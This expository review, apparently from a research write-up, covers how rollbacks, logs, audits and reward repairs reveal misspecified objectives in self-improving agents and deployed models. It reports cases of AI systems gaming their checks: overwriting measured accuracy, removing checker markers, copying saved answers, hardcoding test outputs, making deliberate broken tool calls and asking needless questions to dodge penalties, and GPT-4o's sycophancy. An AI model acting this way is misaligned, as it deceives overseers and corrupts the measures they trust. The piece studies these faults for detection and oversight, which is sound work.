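Undoing updates at random can still miss a harm that takes months to develop. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied one such harm at Google, where users gradually learned to ignore search ads. They showed two groups of users different ads for an extended period, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned. Users who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on ads later. Google used these findings when it halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

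A company could study a support agent in the same way by keeping a random 5% of customers on an old version for 90 days. Comparing them with the other customers would show the total effect of all updates over that time. If everyone then moved to the current version, any remaining difference between the groups would show how past versions had changed the customers, for example by teaching them that asking for help is pointless.

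With 2,000 tickets a day, the comparison group would produce 9,000 tickets in 90 days and the other customers 171,000. If customers normally reopen 10% of tickets, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 10.9%. This estimate assumes tickets are independent, so precision would be lower if some customers wrote often.

A system with five updates a day could accept up to 450 changes in 90 days, and comparing the old version with the updated one would not show which changes did the damage. Undoing updates at random could help identify them. The old version also needs its own copy of the agent's memory for the comparison.

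### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a system has accepted 100 changes and has had no late rollbacks. If each change independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the record suggests, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3%. A quick approximation for longer records is to divide three by the number of changes.

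This limit applies only to harms that somebody would have noticed and acted on. If the outside measure detects half of all harmful changes, the limit on the share of harmful changes doubles:

| Share of harmful changes that lead to a rollback | Highest harmful share compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 0% | 100% |

The last row describes the misdirected agent when developers use the agent's own proxy to decide which changes to roll back. Its rollback record would be the same whether none or all of its changes were harmful.

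A change also counts as evidence only after any harm it caused has had time to appear. If a typical fault takes three weeks to emerge and the agent made 40 of the 100 changes this week, only the other 60 count, and the limit rises to about 5% even with perfect detection. Developers can estimate what share of harmful changes the outside measure detects by inserting some into a test copy, as researchers do to test auditors.

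### A minimum log

To make these checks possible, a log needs more than a score and a decision. The following entries would be enough for another team to repeat the important comparisons:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact copies or fingerprints of the harness, memory and weights before and after the change | Rerunning both versions |
| The proposed change and its expected effect on users | Grouping changes by behaviour |
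| The gate's code, test cases, separate results for each case and number of earlier attempts | Measuring noise and noticing changes to the gate |
| Every rejected or crashed proposal | Drawing a random sample of rejections |
| Results on outside measures, and who or what has seen them | Judging how worn each measure is |
| Who ordered a rollback, when, and on what evidence | Separating the fault from the judgement of the person who found it |
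| Which users or tasks received the change, and for how long | Finding conditions that nobody has tested |
| The last date on which anyone looked for harm | Deciding which changes count towards a clean record |
| Random re-tests and undos, including the probability of selecting each change | Weighting the results correctly |

The log should sit on a separate system that accepts new entries but does not let the agent edit or delete old ones. The agent can submit its proposal and explanation, while the gate's own process submits the scores. Each entry can contain a hash of the previous one, so that if an entry is later altered, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Developers should also restrict what the agent can read, because an agent that can read the outside results can start to optimise for them.

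### A trial with planted flaws

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether people can recognise a misspecified objective from a rollback history. Developers could run one by starting 40 copies of the same self-updating system. For each copy, they would toss a coin to decide whether to leave the proxy sound or plant a known flaw in it, such as counting any closed ticket as resolved. After a few hundred updates, they would give readers the histories without the gates' code and ask which proxies were flawed.

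Out of 40 histories, a reader who guesses would get 20 right on average, with a 4% chance of getting 26 or more. A reader who is right 70% of the time would have about an 80% chance of reaching 26. This sample is therefore large enough to detect a useful level of skill, but not a slight one.

The copies with sound proxies would also need problems, including small test sets, ordinary bugs and changes in the mix of customers. Otherwise, readers could succeed by labelling every messy history as misspecified. The trial should also use several kinds of planted flaw, because readers might recognise early ticket closing but miss a proxy that rewards confident but wrong answers.

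In a comparable test, Bou and colleagues trained a language model with a known reward and then tried to recover that reward from its outputs, using an algorithm that worked from pairs of answers. A trial with histories could instead use readers, giving one group only the scores and decisions and another the full log. Developers could then add the extra entries one at a time to find out which ones improve the readers' judgements enough to be worth collecting.

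## What have audits of self-improving agents found behind their accepted changes?

The published study closest to that trial is *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), which tested whether AI auditors could find flaws planted in code changes. The study then ran one of the auditors on the released histories of five real systems. The auditor flagged at least one edit in most of the changes that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) had made to itself. Other researchers have tested accepted changes on tasks that the agents never saw. Both methods have exposed faults that the scores and decisions did not reveal, though several of these faults have little to do with a wrong objective.

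### Edits that tamper with the harness

An edit counts as harness tampering if it breaks a rule that the harness should obey. In the audit's opening example, most of a large change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. Wang, Zhang and Shao give each case two labels. One is the job that went wrong: running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results, or passing material on to later iterations. The other is the obligation that the edit broke. The examples below are illustrations, apart from the overwritten accuracy:

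| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measure reflects what it is meant to measure | Counting any closed ticket as resolved |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Saving 1.0 in place of the measured accuracy |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its procedure | Scoring the best of three attempts when the rules allow one |
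| Authorization and access | The agent stays within its permissions | Reading the hidden answers |
| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | Rewriting a test that the agent must leave alone |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version | Crediting a version with its parent's score |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving failed tasks out of an average |

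Only the first of these closely matches a misspecified objective. The others can corrupt a perfectly good measure.

To test the auditors, the researchers took recorded changes from the DGM and two other systems. AFlow searches for better workflows of model calls, and HyperAgents can rewrite the routine that proposes its changes. A language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, added one to five pairs of edits to each recorded change. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. When the researchers pointed an auditor to particular lines, the best one, Claude Opus 5, judged 90.4% of cases correctly. Finding the lines was harder:

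| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Planted harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The trained Qwen model flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate means little. Luna was cheap and fairly accurate, and the researchers chose it to audit the real histories. It was worse at explaining what was wrong, and named the correct obligation for only 46% of the planted tampering edits, with missed edits counted as errors.

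The real histories also included ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system that changes its workspace but not its own harness:

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
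| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

It is tempting to correct these rates for Luna's known errors. If Luna flagged 74.9% of bad iterations and 6.3% of clean ones, then a flagged share f would imply a true share of

(f − 0.063) / (0.749 − 0.063)

This gives 83% for the DGM but an impossible 114% for ADAS. The calculation is wrong because Luna's error rates apply to single edits, and one iteration can contain many. If an iteration has n harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937ⁿ. That is 48% for 10 edits and 62% for 15.

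A clean history could therefore come close to the DGM's 63.1% if each iteration had about 15 edits that looked as suspicious as the planted harmless ones. Most ordinary edits are probably less suspicious, because the planted ones were made to resemble tampering. Even so, 63.1% can't be taken as the share of DGM iterations that contain tampering. AFlow's low rate may partly reflect smaller changes. The researchers did inspect a sample of Luna's findings by hand.

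The definition is also very broad, since it applies regardless of the agent's intent or whether the edit helped the new version. A bug that credits a result to the wrong version counts, even if it makes that version less likely to survive. A repair might count too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a hidden scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. The agent added a patch that stopped a single failure from ruining the whole evaluation. This was probably a fair repair, but an auditor could reasonably flag it because it changed how the agent's own score was produced.

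In the DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations survived to the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. Nothing removed these edits, but their persistence is weak evidence that tampering helped a version get selected, because at 1.18 findings per iteration, a version produced by three average DGM changes would already contain about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues also prevented the DGM from modifying its procedure for choosing parents, so a flagged edit to its code did not necessarily affect selection.

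The DGM's developers had already caught one clear case in a side experiment that rewarded versions that stopped inventing the output of tools they had never run. Their checker used markers in the log to detect invented output. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, and the checker reported success. The developers discovered this by examining the code change. Returning to an earlier version would have restored the markers, but removing them would still have been rewarded.

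### Scores that fall in a fuller test

A clean rerun can expose an inflated score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents whose workspace still contained saved results from earlier evaluations. The agents opened these files, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, but the same skill scored 68.1% after the saved files were deleted and file access was removed. Across six sets of tasks, the contaminated runs always scored 100% while the clean ones ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%, so a log of the contaminated scores would have hidden large differences between the skills.

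Rerunning the same test does not help when the test is too narrow. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, gave agents an easy-to-compute public measure to optimise and kept a more realistic one private. One set of 43 tasks came from KernelBench, where agents speed up kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. The public score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the private score was the speed of a full training run using the kernel. In 73.8% of the optimisations, the kernel got faster in isolation but the training run got no faster or failed.

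Some of these kernels had exploited the test. For example, an agent could gain speed by disabling the gradient calculations a model needs to learn, or by handling only the input sizes in the test. But the count also includes real improvements that were too small to matter. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by 0.5%, which ordinary variation in timing can easily hide.

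The second set consisted of ten problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. In this set, 46.8% of optimisations improved the public score without improving the private one. Both scores measured the same goal, but the public score covered a limited number of problem instances and the private score covered the full hidden set. Zhao and colleagues equate reward hacking in this setting with overfitting the public instances. Using more instances would fix this, whereas the kernel agents needed a different measure.

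On KernelBench, reward hacking rose from 26.4% at ten steps to 57.8% at 100, according to the study's abstract, but the full text defines these figures as the gap between success on the public measure and success on the private one. Later steps apparently yielded many more ways to raise the public score than to speed up training. Luck could account for part of the increase in the gap, as it did in Hu and Tang's loops.

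The researchers also tried self-critique. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of its own search, including the code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the test. If it concluded that it was, later prompts included a warning.

| When the model reviewed its search | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
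| After each step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each improvement worked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why a 15% chance of review should work much better than both 10% and 20%, so some of that drop may be noise. The reviews left the public score unchanged, so a version that exploited the test could still win.

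### Testing the parts and the whole

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues built later, defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests of single features minus the pass rate on hidden tests that combine them. In one database program, SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING each worked alone, but a query that used them together failed because the grouping code could not find columns the join had added. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points.

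The gap tends to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But program length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Longer programs are also harder to finish, so part of the trend may reflect honest failures.

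The effect of keeping the best-scoring version, as autoresearch does, varied by coding agent. With OpenAI's Codex, it produced a larger gap than either a tree search or a loop that always continued from its latest version. With OpenCode, the tree search produced the largest gap. With Claude Code, all three methods produced gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

In one tree search, Codex wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Elsewhere in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler. An ordinary log would record the search's largest gain at the point where it abandoned the only version that worked.

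Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most failures came from features that worked only in isolation or from neglected edge cases. The researchers therefore added visible tests of combined features to see whether they would close the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to nine for the database, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Narrow tests were therefore not the whole problem. The agents probably lacked the ability to solve some of these tasks, which a better objective would not fix.

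A different C compiler had a clearer problem with its objective. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision, using a suite of over 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted some that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Its original tests had checked only valid programs, so adding thousands more of the same kind would not have revealed the fault.

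### When agents write their own tests

People chose the tests in all the studies above. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite both a program for playing an Atari game and the tests that judged it. After ten rounds of Pong, the programs from six of seven models scored −21, slightly worse than random play. The agents' own tests gave these programs between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1. The low game scores might reflect a lack of skill, but the high test scores show that the agents' tests were a poor proxy for playing well.

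Guo and colleagues then compared several gates on another game, Breakout. One gate used the agent's own tests and kept the old program and tests if a new version failed. Their proposed gate, SEAL, also kept the old state after a rejection, but it decided by playing hidden games and told the agent only "accept" or "reject". In a further variant, the agent could see the hidden scores. The table gives average game scores over three runs:

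| Model | No gate | Own tests | Hidden games (SEAL) | Hidden games, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The gates behind the second and third columns of scores could both return to the old state, so the scores differ mainly because the gates used different evidence. The difference was negligible for MiniMax. Scores also varied a lot between runs (Doubao's 35.1 has a half-range of 26.0), so the size of each gain is uncertain. The evidence for an improvement is more convincing, because SEAL beat the ungated agent with all six models. Showing the agent its hidden scores never improved the average and sometimes removed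 most of the benefit.

### Decline without a wrong objective

An automatic system can also get worse while using a reasonable measure. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied Pythia, a program that rewrites the prompt a language model uses to find symptoms in medical notes. Pythia judges prompts by their F1 score:

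F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged notes that really mention the symptom and R is the share of true cases that the prompt finds. If a new prompt has a lower F1 than the previous one, Pythia goes back to the previous prompt and treats the failure as an example to avoid.

This rule did not prevent a decline. The researchers developed the prompts on 200 notes and checked them on another 200:

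| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 at iteration 1 | F1 at iteration 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

At iterations 3 and 6, the brain-fog prompt found no true cases in the second set of notes, yet its accuracy was at least 95% because hardly any notes mentioned the symptom.

Scarce data explains Pythia's instability better than a misspecified objective does. At a prevalence of 3%, 200 notes contain only about six cases of brain fog, so finding one more or one fewer changes the share found by 17 percentage points. Massachusetts General Hospital's plain-language summary of the work, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), instead attributes the instability to the system raising its scores by becoming more conservative, which would make the objective misspecified. The paper does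 not support this account, because Pythia compared prompts by F1, which falls to zero when a prompt finds no cases.

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, another agent redirected the search when progress stopped. This raised the brain-fog F1 to 0.47 on the development notes, but F1 on the other notes was zero. In the second, all seven iterations finished before the one that scored best on the development notes was chosen. This avoided the collapse, but iteration 1 was chosen for every symptom, so the six later iterations contributed nothing to the final prompts. For brain fog, this method did not select iteration 2, which would have scored 0.44.

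Tests on held-out tasks can also show that a system has barely improved. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their harness using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers used ten other tasks to choose the best harness, then tested it on the remaining 34. Averaged over three models, the success rate was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness.

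The researchers attribute this to severe overfitting, but the test was small. Each model tried the 34 tasks twice, so one extra success was worth about 1.5 points, and the test could have missed a real gain of several points. There was also little gain to lose, since success on a single attempt rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, when the agents revised and tested the harness on the same tasks. Making five attempts with the original harness and using the tests to pick a successful one gave 82.0%. That method works only if answers can be checked at the time of use, but it shows how easily gains from repeated attempts can be mistaken for improvements to the harness.

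Revising the harness did help in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its whole harness during a game and 43.3 when it could only refine its play, with the same limit on actions. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive frames and marking routes. Each revision only had to work in the game it was made for.

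A change may also look useless because the agent never used it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the model that wrote the updates and the model that worked with them. Changing the writing model made at most 3.1 points of difference on any of three benchmarks, while changing the model that worked with the updates mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained at most 19.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the smaller Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, which already solved most of the tasks.

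On a benchmark of reusable skills, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25.1% of its runs, and a language-model judge found that it followed the skill in 14.2% of those. Opus 4.6 loaded skills in 95.7% of runs and followed them in 75.7% of those. If a new skill raised the success rate by 20 points whenever an agent followed it, the average gain would be 0.7 points for Qwen3-32B (0.251 × 0.142 × 20) and 14.5 points for Opus. A gate would probably reject the skill in the first system and accept it in the second, even though both had the same objective. Recording whether the agent loaded and followed each change would explain the difference.

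### A gate with hidden scores

A self-improving system can also pass these outside checks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the agents searched for solutions using public scores, but the gate accepted or rejected each new agent based on its scores on hidden data. The gate accepted seven of 99 rewrites over eight days in the main run, and two and four rewrites in two further runs. The main run's final agent beat the starting agent on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. It also matched or beat an agent people had developed over two years. Its lower rate of reward hacking, mentioned earlier, was measured in a separate test of kernels in full training runs.

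The hidden gate may not fully explain that lower rate. One accepted rewrite added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that scoring would use private data and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. The researchers did not determine which rewrites reduced the hacking. The scoring-script patch also shows that an agent's code could affect how the hidden evaluation ran, even though the agent could not see the scores. That patch repaired a fault, but a less helpful edit might have affected the evaluation in the same way.

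Even this gate did not produce steady progress on every outside measure. It accepted two more rewrites after the 47th version, and its score rose both times. The final agent did better than version 47 on two of the four outside benchmarks but worse on the other two, machine-learning competitions and weather forecasting. Some of these differences may be noise, but a gate that averages several kinds of task can also accept a rewrite that does worse on one kind if it does better on another.

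## What have rollbacks of deployed models revealed about their objectives?

The agents in those audits worked on benchmarks and experiments, so few people could complain about their accepted changes. Companies that update a publicly used model hear from customers within days. Their cases are the nearest evidence from deployment about self-updating AI, but they are not pure self-modification, because people chose the rewards, approved the releases and ordered the rollbacks. Cursor's case is the closest to self-modification, since its model's own work supplies the data for the next version. The companies also decided which failures to publish, so the cases cannot show how common such failures are.

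### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it writes and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. The reward combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

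The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, and report that this version was called HH internally. Users preferred its answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test to weigh against the good results, and the company released HH.

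Users complained right away. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It edited the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery and began the rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison likened OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving test results more weight than the testers' judgment. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had been trained on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test that counts approval, so the A/B tests were not an independent check on this update and missed the problem.

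The testers' unease and the public complaints were outside measures, and they could be right even while the average rating stayed high, because a compliment that pleases someone the first time may grate by the fiftieth. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

### Several changes, one fault

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Changes that are acceptable individually can encourage sycophancy when combined. In a hypothetical case, the main signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 1.0 relative to a candid one, and each of three changes raises it by 0.4. With one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.6 lower than the candid one. With all three, it scores 0.2 higher, so training starts to encourage flattery.

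In this example, removing any one of the three changes removes the incentive to flatter. An engineer who removed only the thumbs-up signal would see the problem disappear and might call that signal the cause, but removing either of the other changes would have the same effect. The real changes were not all rewards, so the arithmetic is only an analogy, but it is a reason to be cautious about blaming a single change. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that teams examining HH found it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

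The previous version is further evidence that the problem extended beyond one release. OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The same fault in two consecutive versions points more to a lasting incentive than to one bad release, though they could also share it because OpenAI built one on the other or reused training data.

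The rollback did not change any incentive, but OpenAI also planned to change the reward by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if users tire of flattery, though the effect depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Daily return by users would have been a poor measure, since HH raised it. Fortune (2025) reported that experts thought fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how developers train models.

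A rise in use is not enough to show that users are better off. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended paying attention to return visits by saying that people come back to a product they find useful, which is often true. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In October 2025, an OpenAI memo still set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

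The useful evidence here came from finding out what the update's training rewarded. Counting rollbacks would have been of little use because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If HH, the rolled-back update, was one of the five, the rollback rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 72%.

### Cursor: a new version every five hours

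Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from the people who use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text or code) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
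4. It runs the new checkpoint on several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so the training data come from the version Cursor is about to retrain, or one very close to it. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

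Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty.

Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 30% chance of success, the average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken tool call gets 0, which is better. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without any plan. Each penalty makes an ordinary failed attempt less likely, which leaves more probability for other outputs, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they get −1, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success.

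The other way was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention.

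With the same illustrative rewards, an edit with a 40% chance of being right has an average reward of −0.2, so asking a question is better if it carries no penalty. If each needless question carried a penalty of 0.3, Composer would do better to make that edit and ask only when its chance of being right fell below 35%. Jackson and colleagues say they modified the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but they do not give the formula.

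They caught the questioning through monitoring but do not explain how they noticed the broken calls. Continuously monitoring the editing rate also guards against declines too small for a canary to detect in a single update. If each version made 0.5% fewer edits than the last, a week of updates every five hours would reduce editing by about 16%.

Other measures might even have improved. Suppose Composer edits code in response to 100 requests and users keep 60 of the edits. It then starts asking questions instead of editing for the 40 riskiest requests, 12 of which would have led to an edit worth keeping. Users now keep 48 of 60 edits, so the success rate has risen from 60% to 80% even though users get a fifth fewer useful edits.

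In Cursor's published A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits persisting in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. A model could improve the first two figures by avoiding difficult edits, without becoming more useful. Jackson and colleagues do not report the editing rate in that test, or whether the test came before or after they changed the reward.

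### Why a reward repair is stronger evidence than a rollback

A rollback replaces the faulty version but doesn't show whether the fault came from a bug, bad luck or the reward. Developers can test whether the reward was a cause by changing only the reward, continuing training and checking whether the behaviour changes. If Composer had asked more questions because users' requests had become vaguer, changing the reward would not have removed that cause.

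Cursor's evidence could be stronger. Its users and tasks change from week to week, and developers tend to step in when a measure looks unusually bad, so some recovery may be due to chance. A cleaner test would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same interactions, one with the old reward and the other with the new. If only the copy with the old reward kept asking more questions, that would be very strong evidence against the old reward.

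Cursor's mistake with the broken calls was in choosing which examples to keep, not in scoring them, so whether it counts as a misspecified objective depends on the definition. Training still favoured failing in a way that carried no penalty, which made the proxy misspecified even if every individual score was sensible.

Neither repair needed a rollback, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention one. A count of rollbacks would leave out both faults, as it would other faults fixed by forward repairs, so the history would also need to include each change to the reward and the reason for it.

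### Do real users make reward hacking harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real use exposes cheating that simulated tasks miss. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing else shows that it cheated. In real use, users want working code and notice when they don't get it, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

The GPT-4o case partly supports the view that real users make a reward hack easier to detect. Within three days, users exposed the model's flattery, which OpenAI's offline tests had missed. But users had also given the ratings that rewarded it, and those in the A/B test had preferred HH. The same person can press thumbs-up on a flattering answer and complain about flattery a week later. Users' reactions therefore help with detection if some of them are kept out of the reward and someone reads them.

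User reactions are harder to use as an independent check on a model when the company also trains on them. If Cursor trains Composer to avoid dissatisfied follow-ups, for example, a fall in follow-ups may mean that Composer writes better code or that it has learned to avoid obvious grounds for complaint. Asking a clarifying question instead of doing the work could have this effect, because the question looks conscientious and the user cannot tell that the model could have done the work.

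Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is correct but does not help, because reward hacking occurs where the reward fails to do so.

Timing also limits what user feedback can reveal. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to discover that a program will not run, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge finished work. But finished work can also have hidden faults, and fewer responses would mean fewer chances to notice a pattern.

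### The goblin reward

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a less serious fault to its reward: its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. It counted "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for the word to be included. Use of the word had risen by 175%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed, and that investigation did not identify a cause.

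The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblins each as other responses:

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared training answers to the same task, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward for sounding nerdy scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This is more direct than inferring the objective from a rollback, because it shows how the reward scored different behaviour on the same task. It isn't quite conclusive, because the answers with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, and playfulness was what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could check this by replacing only the creature in each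 answer and scoring it again.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality. During training, the habit had spread to answers produced without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI had then used some model-written answers as examples for further training. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered such mentions out of its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress them for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent.

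Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but the original complaint was about overfamiliarity, which is much harder to measure. A drop in goblin mentions would not show that OpenAI had fixed the overfamiliarity.

### Claude Code: faults outside the reward

By contrast, none of the three changes that hurt Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came from a reward used in training. Two were the bug that kept clearing the model's reasoning and the instruction to write shorter messages, both described above. The third came on 4 March, when Anthropic chose to lower the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen.

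In Anthropic's tests, the lower effort setting had made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Those results may well have been accurate, but Anthropic misjudged whether its users cared more about intelligence or speed. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, yet most people kept the default and complaints continued. After 34 days, Anthropic made high effort the default again.

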